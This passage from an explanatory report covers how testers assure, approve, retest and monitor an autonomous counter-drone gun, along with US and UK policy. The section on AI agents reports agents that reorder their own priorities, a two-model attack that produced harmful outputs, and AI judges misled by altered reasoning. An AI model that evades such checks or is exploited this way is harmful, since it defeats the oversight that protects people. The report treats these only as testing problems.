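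| Subclaim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognition:** the software wrongly orders fire on at most 1 in 100 passes by friendly aircraft | 299 independent passes without a wrong order | No medical helicopter took part |
| **Firing limits:** the gun fires outside its sector at most once in 100,000 hours | 2,000 hours with no more than 11 dangerous approaches to the edge, and 3,688 staged demands on the turret's protection without a failure | The aiming software and the monitor may share an angle sensor |
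| **Supervision:** supervisors veto at least nine in ten wrong orders in time | 29 independent trials without a miss | Every trial showed the supervisor a single drone |

The recognition and supervision claims can be multiplied together. If 100 friendly aircraft pass each year, the system wrongly orders fire on at most 1 in 100, and the supervisor fails to stop at most 1 in 10 of those orders, then the gun wrongly fires at most 100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The requirement in the earlier example allowed only 1 wrong order in 1,000 passes because it assumed the supervisor would stop none of them. Including the supervisor reduces testing by about 2,700 passes, but the case now depends on the supervisor stopping at least 9 in 10 wrong orders.

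The multiplication is valid only if supervisors veto nine in ten of the wrong orders that actually occur. They may catch far fewer when several drones approach, as in the earlier example with five. If they catch only half overall, the gun will wrongly fire about once every two years. The top claim would then be false even if both sets of trials were flawless, because the error is in multiplying their results.

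The team can address this doubt by repeating the supervisor trials with three drones. If the results are poor, it can narrow the claim to single drones, improve the screen, or stop giving the supervisor credit and fly the extra passes. It also needs a separate case that the gun stops enough drones.

As with the turret's protection, the team needs 97.5 per cent confidence in each of these two claims to be at least 95 per cent confident that both are true. That takes 368 passes and 36 supervisor trials, all without a failure.

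### AMLAS and the recognition claim

The 299 passes show how often the gun goes wrong, but give a reviewer little idea why a classifier that learned from examples should work at all. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at York published in 2021, is a method for building that part of the case. It has six stages, and each produces its own piece of the argument:

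1. **Scope.** The team uses the hazard analysis to decide what the gun needs from the classifier, such as never labelling a crewed aircraft as a drone at close range.
2. **Requirements.** It turns that need into measurable limits on errors, and lists the conditions, such as haze and low sun, in which they apply.
3. **Data.** It shows that the images suit those requirements, and keeps separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for independent verification.
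4. **Learning.** The developers justify their choice of model and settings and report their test results.
5. **Verification.** Other people test the model on images the developers have never used.
6. **Deployment.** The team shows that the model still works on the gun's own camera and computer, and that the gun copes when the model is wrong.

A reviewer could discover at the data stage that the supplier had no pictures of medical helicopters, long before anyone paid for a flight. But AMLAS covers only the learned component, and it is intended mainly for models that stop learning before deployment. It wouldn't reveal the danger of a helicopter flying behind a correctly labelled drone, so the team still needs to analyse the whole gun.

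### Licensing a system on evidence

The Institute for Defense Analyses proposal would make assurance cases the basis for the restricted licences described earlier. As Tate and colleagues point out, a driver's licence means only that evidence such as a training course, a road test and a driving record is good enough to let its holder drive certain vehicles on certain roads. It doesn't prove that the holder will drive well.

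A licensing authority for the gun could likewise combine mathematical proofs, test results, operating history and the developer's record. It could license the gun only with particular crews, because the crew and the gun have to work well together. The authority needs assurance that any weapon will obey commands, and Tate and colleagues write that for an adaptive weapon it also needs assurance that the system will "dependably command itself".

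The proposal relies on "normative oracles", which are independent standards for judging behaviour. Each has an answer key, a grader and a score. For the gun, the key might require it to stop tracking within half a second of a veto, the grader would be a program that reads the logs, and the score would be the share of vetoes the gun obeyed in time. Engineers can sometimes build such a check into the system as a monitor, but the monitor then needs its own test. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787's transponder software that developers overlooked because a built-in check had no such test. The developers had turned a check for misaligned data packets into a routine that handled them, but nobody set a standard for the routine or measured it in testing. They therefore didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the aircraft took to recover.

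A system may also score well for the wrong reasons, so the authority needs records of what it perceived and decided, as with the Uber crash described earlier. *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) argues that such records also help with prediction. If testers know that a vehicle avoids trees for the right reasons, they have better grounds for trusting it in a forest where they haven't tested it. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) adds that testers can't simply rely on the system to report its own reasons, because they would have to verify those reports too.

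The team needs to draft the assurance case before its first trial. Tate's *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (2019) describes planning backwards from the case to its arguments, the evidence they need, the measurements that supply that evidence and the instruments that take them. A team that writes the case after the trials may find that nobody recorded evidence it needs, such as what the supervisor's screen showed.

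The proposal is unfinished because, as Tate and colleagues found, even the safety literature, the most advanced in the field, offered few concrete ways to combine licences for separate modules into one for a whole system. The same problem arises with the gun's recognition and supervision, and a licensing authority would have to solve it case by case.

### Britain's rules

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, requires teams to analyse the safety risks that AI introduces and include them in the system's wider safety case. Teams must also demonstrate safe behaviour when the AI receives inputs from outside its operating envelope. They "should" provide evidence that they have tested enough, such as how much of the envelope the tests covered, but JSP 936 uses "should" for good practice and "must" for compulsory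 requirements.

In conventional software, safety engineers rely on being able to trace a requirement for the whole system to the code that fulfils it and back again. The ministry recognises that they cannot do this with machine learning. No particular weight in the gun's classifier fulfils the requirement to spare helicopters, so the team must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together achieve the intent of that requirement.

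JSP 936 also uses the term "assurance risk" for risk that comes from weaknesses in the assurance process itself, such as imprecise requirements or unpredictable behaviour. If that risk is too high, the armed forces must not adopt the AI. This rule is important because a team can otherwise respond to a lack of evidence by writing a longer report. But the ministry gives no threshold, so someone still has to judge when the risk is too high.

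A team may be able to argue that the AI is no riskier than whatever it replaces. If human gunners wrongly engage one friendly aircraft in 200, an autonomous gun could meet that standard without being perfect. But the team would need to test the gunners in the same conditions and account for the risk that identical guns fail together.

In its covering note, the ministry described the rules as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* (2025) reports that each major defence organisation had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI by 2025. In 2026 the Defence AI Centre published a handbook for practitioners. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes its templates for model cards, which record a model's purpose, performance and limits, and system cards, which do the same for the whole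 system and its surroundings. The handbook also has a process map showing what evidence teams need and who they should escalate problems to. The handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

Contracts may be the next difficulty. If the gun's contract doesn't give the ministry access to the training data, the ministry's reviewers can't check whether the data includes the medical helicopters. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that recent reforms made British procurement faster without necessarily addressing what is unusual about AI. It recommends redesigning contracts and building a market for assurance.

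### When the case becomes paperwork

Britain has seen an assurance case fail badly. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had most likely reached a hot-air pipe, in a part of the aircraft where the design had put the two dangerously close for decades.

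BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod to find dangers of this kind. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the case as a paperwork exercise. BAE handed over its work with about 40 per cent of the hazards still open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and didn't make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without properly checking the reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

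The gun's team could make the same mistake. If three other bases have used the gun for a year without an accident, its engineers may start by believing it is safe and look for documents that support that belief. But if 100 friendly aircraft passed each base that year, a gun that wrongly fired on 1 in 300 passes would still have about a 37 per cent chance of causing no accidents.

Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that even careful people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She thought analysts should instead try to show that the system is *unsafe*, early enough to change the design. She also noted that there was little evidence that safety cases work better than other approaches.

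Her first objection is persuasive, but it also applies to certification by checklist, because an engineer who believes the gun is safe can tick boxes just as selectively. A written argument at least gives opponents something to challenge, if they have the time, access and authority to do so. Her point about evidence is harder to answer. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the aircraft. He also suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming from the start that the system is safe.

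### Looking for what would defeat the claim

Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, makes the search for objections part of the case. The team records defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim or its support might be wrong. For the recognition claim, these might include:

- **The claim is false.** A simulator search has found a flight path on which the gun orders fire at a helicopter, and the gun repeats the mistake on the range.
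- **The evidence is unreliable.** The logging computer stopped for ten minutes each afternoon, so some of the 299 passes may include an order that nobody recorded.
- **The evidence is sound but doesn't support the claim.** All the passes took place over land, and the base's sector faces the sea.

The team investigates each defeater. It may find evidence that removes the doubt, change the gun, or narrow the claim. If a small doubt remains, the team records it in the case as a residual doubt so that the official who approves the gun can see it. By Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, the case is finished when nobody can identify a remaining doubt that would change the decision. This depends on who is looking, so a team without a helicopter pilot will probably miss some defeaters.

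They also want evidence that distinguishes the claim from its opposite. Suppose a good gun wrongly orders fire on 1 in 10,000 passes and a bad one on 1 in 100. The table shows how likely each gun is to produce a result the supplier would want to include in the case.

| Evidence | Chance with a good gun | Chance with a bad gun | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successful demonstration of 5 passes | 99.95 per cent | 95 per cent | 1.05 |
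| 100 clean passes | 99 per cent | 37 per cent | 2.7 |
| 299 clean passes | 97 per cent | 5 per cent | 20 |

The demonstration is weak evidence because a bad gun would nearly always pass it too. Twenty certificates showing that the supplier followed its own procedures could be even less informative. Asking how likely the same evidence would be if the gun were bad is a good defence against confirmation bias and takes very little time.

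Independent challenge is the other defence. The reviewers shouldn't depend on the supplier or the programme manager for their next contract, and they should be able to order new trials. One way to measure their work is to plant mistakes in a copy of the case, such as a missing helicopter type or a duplicated flight log, and count how many they find. If they find only 4 of 10, their approval is weak evidence that the real case is sound. The Nimrod's adviser would probably have failed such a test because it hadn't read the reports.

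### Putting a number on the whole case

An official may reasonably ask how likely the top claim is to be true. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each of the three subclaims and 90 per cent sure that the argument joining them is right. Without knowing how the doubts are related, the assessor can add them up:

confidence ≥ 1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.75

Confidence could be as high as 90 per cent if the doubts all arise in the same circumstances, and is about 77 per cent if they are independent. The largest doubt is about the argument, and the assessor chose its size rather than deriving it from a trial.

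Researchers have proposed more elaborate calculations, including networks of conditional probabilities and rules for combining degrees of belief. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such methods in 2017 and showed that they could give implausible results. They also found that proponents usually illustrated their methods with an example instead of testing whether they worked. Even a simple average can hide a weak part of the case. If confidence is 99 per cent in firing limits, 99 per cent in supervision and 20 per cent in recognition, the average is 73 per cent, but the top claim depends on all three, so confidence in it can't exceed 20 per cent.

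A single number also leaves out how bad things are if the claim is false. Suppose the assessor is 95 per cent sure that the software wrongly orders fire on at most 1 in 100 passes, and thinks that otherwise it might do so on 1 in 10. The chance of a wrong order on the next pass could then be

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0145

or about 1 in 69. The average rate of wrong shots could be one every seven years instead of one every ten, even if the supervisor is as good as the team thinks. To keep the average at one in ten years, the team needs stronger evidence than a 95 per cent chance of just meeting the limit.

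These calculations help the team compare doubts and decide what to test next. In this example, the team would gain more from checking the joining argument than from flying another hundred passes. But a confidence of 77 per cent in the whole case shouldn't replace the list of doubts behind it, and the figure doesn't account for any doubt that wasn't recorded.

### When the system is an AI agent

The argument that test results will hold in the field is much harder to make for agentic AI. An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps using tools and a memory. Suppose the coastal base uses one to recommend which of ten guns should engage each incoming drone. The agent reads radar reports, queries other agents about ammunition and consults its record of earlier attacks.

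Richard and colleagues studied AI agents in military command and control. The Pentagon announced one such programme, Agent Network, in June 2026 and promised to test it rigorously. The researchers screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 testing and evaluation practices. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They examined what each practice assumes about the system under test and identified eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents.

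| Assumption behind existing tests | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | It invents new sequences of actions as it works |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and systems are known before deployment | It can gain tools and further agents in service |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
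| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory can change its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | It can reorder its own priorities |
| Components behave together much as they did alone | Agents send each other free-form text that no tester supplied |
| A person can understand the system and intervene in time | It is opaque, changes over time and may act too fast |

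Richard and colleagues conclude that the weakest part of the assurance case is the argument connecting the test results to the claim. The base can state a sensible claim about its agent and collect honest results, but it no longer has a good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. In one of their scenarios, the agent's memory causes this problem. The agent passes its picture of the sea from one watch to the next, mixing its inferences with real observations. The incoming officer can't tell which are which, and since nobody has changed the software, nothing prompts a new test.

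Agents that are safe individually can also be unsafe when combined. In one experiment the researchers cite, an attacker got harmful results 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, although each model alone complied less than 3 per cent of the time. These figures don't apply to a military headquarters, because the experiment involved a deliberate attacker, but they illustrate the risk. Tests of the combined system may also be too noisy to be informative. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported benefit was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

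For seven of the eight assumptions, the researchers worked out what a tester would need to show instead. The result is ten claims that an assurance case could contain.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a bounded role and setting | Scenarios sampled from a declared envelope | War is harder to describe in advance than road traffic |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if its result looks acceptable | Step-by-step review of recorded actions | Human review is slow, and AI judges are unreliable |
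| A checker blocks forbidden high-consequence actions | Formal rules between the agent and its tools | Broad mission goals are too vague to turn into rules |
| Testers can tell real changes in behaviour from normal variation | Many runs from the same starting memory | A good average can hide severe instability |
| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it is justified | Logs, replays and deliberate changes to memory | Logs show what the agent used, not what changed its behaviour |
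| Corrections reach everything that depends on them in time | Tracing which conclusions relied on a withdrawn fact | Harm can build up before the correction arrives |
| Confidence in separate agents is re-established for the whole group | Tests of the group in different arrangements | Results cover only the scenarios tried |
| Testers can observe and characterise messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Standard formats for handing over tasks are still emerging |
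| Testers can trace failures and follow how errors spread | Known faults inserted at handovers | Checks may miss a message that is well formed but false |
| Testers can detect and describe new group behaviour | Long-term monitoring of the agents | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

The evidence for these claims also needs checking, for example when it comes from AI judges, which are models that grade another agent's actions. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They recommend using such judges to explore results and decide what to examine first, but not for certification.

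The study proposes a list of methods, most of which nobody has tried in command and control. It infers the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and tests, not from its own experiments, and classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. It also excludes conventional machine learning, so it isn't a reason to reject the assurance case for the gun's own classifier.

Broad claims such as "the agent assigns drones safely" have no adequate support in the public record, the researchers conclude. They think four narrower kinds of claim may be recoverable as methods mature: that the agent stays within a bounded mission, that its steps are correct as well as its result, that enforceable rules constrain it while it runs, and that testers know how much its behaviour varies. For the coastal base, these might become:

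- The agent only recommends assignments among ten named guns, during alerts, and can't add tools or other agents.
- Reviewers can identify an assignment that relied on an outdated radar report, even if the gun hit its drone.
- A separate program rejects any assignment to a gun that has reported a fault or has no ammunition.
- From a stated starting memory, the agent leaves the nearest drone unassigned in at most 1 in 100 runs of a stated attack.

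Supporting the last claim would require 299 independent runs without a failure, each starting from the same memory. The claim would no longer describe the agent after it had stored a month of attacks in memory, unless the base reset that memory before each alert. A reset would make the evidence easier to apply, but the agent would lose whatever it had learned about the enemy. Where the base can't get evidence, Richard and colleagues recommend giving the remaining uncertainty an owner and an expiry condition.

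They didn't derive claims for the eighth assumption, that a person can supervise the agent, because this requires experiments with people and a stable baseline for judging how much those people rely on the agent. The base therefore can't reuse the nine-in-ten veto rate from the gun's case. An officer who could spot a helicopter behind one drone may not know why the agent assigned six drones to four guns, so the team would have to measure how often that officer rejects a bad assignment in time.

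## Deciding to field the system, and retesting it after changes

The assurance case for the perimeter gun goes to an official who can approve the gun, restrict it or send it back for more work. That official should also have the operational testers' report, a legal review, the results of any senior review, and a written statement of the remaining risk. The approval covers only the version the testers examined, so if the supplier delivers a retrained classifier a month later, the approval does not cover it.

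### Who approves the gun

In their report, operational testers judge whether the gun is effective (it stops drones) and suitable (an ordinary base unit can keep it running). The report is most useful if it gives separate results for each condition. If the gun stopped 38 of 50 drones by day and 21 of 50 at night, its overall rate of 59 per cent would fall just short of a 60 per cent requirement, but the official could use the separate results to approve it for daytime only.

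*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), says that US law requires the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to approve the operational test plans of major programmes. A base gun would probably be too small to count as a major programme, so an Army test organisation might plan the trials, run them and write the report without the director's involvement. The testers advise the acquisition official who decides whether to field the gun. That official may field it despite their criticism, but the criticism stays on record.

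Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 also requires some autonomous weapons to be reviewed by the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The perimeter gun is probably exempt, so fewer people outside the service would examine its evidence.

In the legal review, lawyers determine whether the law of armed conflict forbids the weapon in some or all uses. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have ratified it to do this. The United States has not ratified it, but the Pentagon's own rules require a review. For the gun, the lawyers need the error rate on helicopters in each condition and a map of where missed rounds land. They should also state which changes to the gun would reopen their review. Vincent reported that, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of November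 2026, military organisations send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the legal adviser of its counter-drone task force. That adviser could notice if two bases were relying on different test results for the same gun.

Finally, someone has to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after testing and design measures. The US military's system-safety standard, in its 2012 edition, grades each hazard by its severity and by how often engineers expect it during the system's life. If the gun will fire at a friendly aircraft once in ten years and stays in service for twenty, the risk is high. Only the service's top acquisition official can accept it, so the base commander can't. The acceptance might read:

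> I accept that the gun at the coastal base, running software version 7 within its approved envelope, may fire at a friendly aircraft once in ten years on average. Testers have not tried it against more than three drones. This acceptance ends on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the software, the camera or the site changes.

Britain holds individuals more firmly responsible for such risks. After the Nimrod inquiry, its armed forces appointed "duty holders", named officers who are personally accountable for risks to life in military flying, which gives them a strong reason to read the safety case. An officer who can't reduce a risk to a tolerable level must refer it to a more senior duty holder or stop the activity.

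### Retesting after a change

When version 8 arrives, testers first classify the change by the evidence it could invalidate.

| Change | Evidence that still holds | What testers do |
|---|---|---|
| New layout on the supervisor's screen | Tests of the classifier and turret | Repeat the supervisor trials |
| Higher score threshold for firing | The classifier's stored scores | Recalculate the decisions, then fly some live attacks |
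| Retrained classifier | The proof and staged tests of the turret's protection | Repeat the recognition tests and measure again how often the turret approaches the sector's edge |
| New camera | Tests of the turret and ammunition | Repeat the recognition tests and supervisor trials, and measure delays |
| Move to another base | Tests of separate parts | Build a new operational profile and test recognition against local backgrounds |
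| New enemy decoy, with no change to the gun | Tests without the decoy | Run trials with the decoy |

A new decoy is easy to overlook because no software release prompts a retest. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing therefore requires a plan for noticing changes in the environment as well as in the design.

The testers then run regression tests, a fixed set of scenarios for checking whether a change has broken something that used to work. The gun's set should include every scenario that has caused a failure so far, a sample of ordinary attacks, and situations from the hazard analysis, such as a helicopter behind a drone. Computers can run most of these overnight.

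Suppliers gradually learn to pass a fixed set of test images. Suppose a supplier submits 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 5 per cent, and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on 1,000 hidden images. If the versions' errors are unrelated, that version will typically have a measured error rate of about 3.7 per cent, even though it is no better than the others. Testers can limit this effect by reporting only a pass or a fail and by regularly replacing some of the images.

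Testers also need new scenarios similar to those the change was meant to handle. If engineers retrained the classifier to recognise a six-rotor drone over the sea, testers should fly that drone over land and at other distances. They should also show the classifier gulls and distant helicopters over the sea, because a model that has learned to label more things as drones may now mislabel these too.

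Differential testing helps find changes nobody expected. Testers run the old and new versions on, say, 100,000 tracks recorded in peacetime, and examine by hand only the tracks on which the versions disagree. A small team can check 400 disagreements in a few days. The method can't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

### Comparing two versions on the same scenarios

Suppose testers run versions 7 and 8 on the same 1,000 recordings, 800 of drones and 200 of crewed aircraft, and get these results:

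| | Version 8 right | Version 8 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 7 right** | 880 | 20 |
| **Version 7 wrong** | 40 | 60 |

Version 7 is right 900 times and version 8 is right 920 times, a gain of 2 percentage points. If b is the number of recordings that only version 8 gets right, c the number that only version 7 gets right, and n the total, the standard error of the gain is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

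or about 0.8 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points, so version 8 is probably better overall. With a different 1,000 recordings for each version, the interval would have run from −0.5 to 4.5, and the testers couldn't have ruled out that version 8 was worse. To get the same precision that way, they would need about 5,500 recordings in total.

The overall gain hides a serious problem, which appears when the testers sort the disagreements by type of object:

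| | Only version 8 right | Only version 7 right |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 40 | 14 |
| Crewed aircraft | 0 | 6 |

Version 7 labelled all 200 aircraft correctly, but version 8 labelled six of them as drones. That is an error rate of 3 per cent, and the true rate could be nearly 6 per cent. The gun's assurance case allows only 1 per cent, so version 8 shouldn't control the gun, despite its better score.

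The team should set its rule for accepting a new version before seeing the results. Otherwise someone who wants the new version will point to the overall gain. The rule might allow no new mistakes on crewed aircraft and a loss of at most 2 percentage points on drones.

Even if version 8 had labelled all 200 aircraft correctly, the testers could have ruled out only error rates above about 1.5 per cent. They would still have to fly 299 new passes to support the 1 per cent claim. Recordings also can't show what the camera would have seen if version 8 had turned it towards a different object, so testers need a simulator or live flights to test those cases.

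### Fielding in stages

With staged fielding, a few guns go into service first so that a fault the testers missed does less harm. But a small first stage is less likely to expose the fault. If a fault appears on average once in 1,000 days of operation per gun, one gun has a 9 per cent chance of showing it in 90 days, while twenty guns have an 83 per cent chance.

The bases can get most of the benefit of both by running version 8 in the background on all twenty guns while version 7 stays in control. They would record what version 8 would have done and investigate where it differs from what version 7 did. Version 8 should run on a separate computer, since the extra load could otherwise slow the monitor that protects the turret. If version 8 does well, one base could put it through the same sequence of restricted licences as the first version, and other bases could follow.

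### Monitoring, withdrawal and expiry

The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to support monitoring of the fielded system, including automatic alerts and ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. For the gun, a useful measure is the number of harmless tracks the software flags each day. If it averages ten a day and the flags are independent, it will flag 20 or more only about once in 290 days. If a dirty lens doubles the average, an alert set at 20 has a 53 per cent chance of going off each day. Birds arrive in flocks, so the flags they cause are not independent, and a base should set the alert from its own records and adjust it for the migration season.

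The software's flags don't include the drones it misses, so the base has to fly a known drone at the gun regularly, perhaps once a week, without warning the crew and with the firing circuit disconnected. If the share of drones the software flags has fallen from 95 to 60 per cent, it has an 87 per cent chance of missing the drone at least once in four flights.

The base should agree in advance what will lead it to restrict or withdraw the gun:

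| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The gun fires at a friendly aircraft or outside its sector | Disarm every gun with the same software |
| Supervisors veto two wrong orders to fire at friendly aircraft in a three-month period | Require a soldier to approve each shot |
| The software misses two of a month's four test drones | Repeat the recognition tests and bring in another defence |
| The turret's protection fails its regular check | Disarm that gun until engineers repair it |

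The assurance case allows about one wrong order a year. A gun that just met this limit would give two or more wrong orders in a three-month period less than 3 per cent of the time, so two in that period are good grounds for restricting it. The bases should disarm the guns after a single shot at a friendly aircraft, because all of them may have the same fault, even though one shot wouldn't prove that the estimate of once in ten years was wrong. Returning to version 6 might restore the defence sooner, unless the enemy already knows how to fool that version.

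Evidence also goes out of date even when nothing has gone wrong. Brakes wear, soldiers move to other posts and enemies buy different drones. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would make each official verification of an autonomous weapon valid for three years. If a third of the gun's supervisors leave each year, only 30 per cent of those the testers assessed will still be there after three years. Each kind of evidence therefore needs its own expiry date. Results from the supervisor trials might stay valid for a year and the brake measurements for six months, while the recognition results would lapse as soon as anyone retrained the classifier.

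### The case for speed

The Pentagon's leaders want to field new systems much faster. The January 2026 AI strategy from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding (Department of War, 2026). Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law, and ordered officials to make it possible to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release.

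Directive 3000.09 and the testing manual are Pentagon policy, not law. On a literal reading, the board could therefore waive much of the testing they require. The legal requirement for operational testing mainly covers major programmes, so it would do little to stop the board from waiving tests for a small one like the gun.

There are good arguments for fielding systems quickly. Stanley (2026), testifying for the Pentagon in the House, pointed to the use of AI in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. He said the question was now how to extend it to three million users, no longer whether it works. Delay can also kill people, because a base still waiting for its gun may be as exposed as Tower 22 was.

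Delaying the gun would let more drones through, and the number is easy to estimate. Flying 2,995 helicopter passes instead of 299 takes about five more weeks. If the commander expects 20 attacks a year on the base and the gun stops 60 per cent of them, the wait lets about 1.2 more drones through. In return, the highest rate of wrong orders consistent with the tests falls from one a year to one in ten years, which is probably worth the wait in peacetime. In a war with 200 attacks a year, the wait would let about 12 more drones through. The commander might reasonably field the gun after 299 passes, with a soldier approving each shot while testers fly the rest.

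The 30-day rule is aimed at commercial AI models, so it probably wouldn't apply to the gun's classifier, but it could apply to an agent that assigns drones to guns. Thirty days is enough for some useful tests if the team prepares them in advance. At five minutes each, 299 simulated attacks take about 25 hours, and 29 supervisor trials at one per eight-hour shift take ten days. A team that first has to write the scenarios and agree on the right answers would probably run out of time. The Pentagon's testing manual doesn't help, because it excludes generative AI.

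Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the barriers should have been removed long ago. But they argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because soldiers learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. They also note that in May the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them.

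Testing may also cause less of the delay than it appears to. GAO found in 2025 that 79 major programmes were expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability. Tests often revealed the problems that caused delays, but GAO traced many of those problems to unrealistic plans made much earlier. It recommended involving testers from the start and testing in short cycles. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

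Some of Hegseth's changes could save time without removing tests. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that the counter-drone task force will keep a shared library of technical data and hazard assessments for weapon safety reviews. A second base that buys the gun could reuse the first base's analysis of the turret and spend its time on local aircraft and backgrounds.

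The White House's June 2026 memorandum called for both faster AI adoption and rigorous testing. Besides the update to Directive 3000.09, it ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days (by 3 October) and a plan for an AI test range. As of December 2026, there is no confirmation of whether officials have delivered the methods. The memorandum calls for publishing them only "where appropriate", so outside testers may never see them.

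### Fewer people to check the tests

Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and that the number had risen to 45 by September. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, but the number of programmes per post still rose from 2.1 before the cuts to 3.8 with 45 posts.

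Some of the programmes removed from the list had finished testing and others had merged or ended, so not every removal reduced scrutiny. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that while the changes streamlined some processes, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff pointed to gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming, one of the conditions in which the gun most needs testing. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a case of this.

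A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) highlights another GAO finding, that the testing office lost senior civilians whose rank had put it on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programmes. More junior staff may find it harder to tell those leaders that a weapon isn't ready.

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey, published in October 2026, of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. That is partly reassuring, because a careful team should find some. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, which is more worrying. Some of the projects were at an early stage, but monitoring a gun, for example, depends on what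 it records, and engineers have to decide that before they build it.

### What pending rules would require

Two Senate bills from June 2026 would turn much of the Pentagon's testing policy into law, so the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive it. One is the Coons–Reed bill. The other is the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, known as the HALO Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced. They differ in ways that matter for the gun:

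| | Coons–Reed bill | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|
| After a change | A "substantially similar" variant keeps its verification | A material change to the algorithm, mission, site, targets or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review |
| After fielding | Monitoring, and tests of further changes | The same, plus cyber tests every quarter and a central record of incidents |
| The perimeter gun | Probably exempt, even from the testing rules | Must undergo testing, and also needs senior review if it covers a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure |

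The Coons–Reed wording could create a loophole for retrained classifiers. Versions 7 and 8 of the gun's software have the same design and nearly the same score, so an official might call them substantially similar, even though version 8 mistakes helicopters for drones. Anyone planning a test should check whether either bill has advanced since June.

The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that creating it requires legislation. The deadlines she reports cover matters such as choosing a commander and discussing buying powers with Congress, but not testing. If the command buys its own weapons, someone will have to decide who tests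 them independently.
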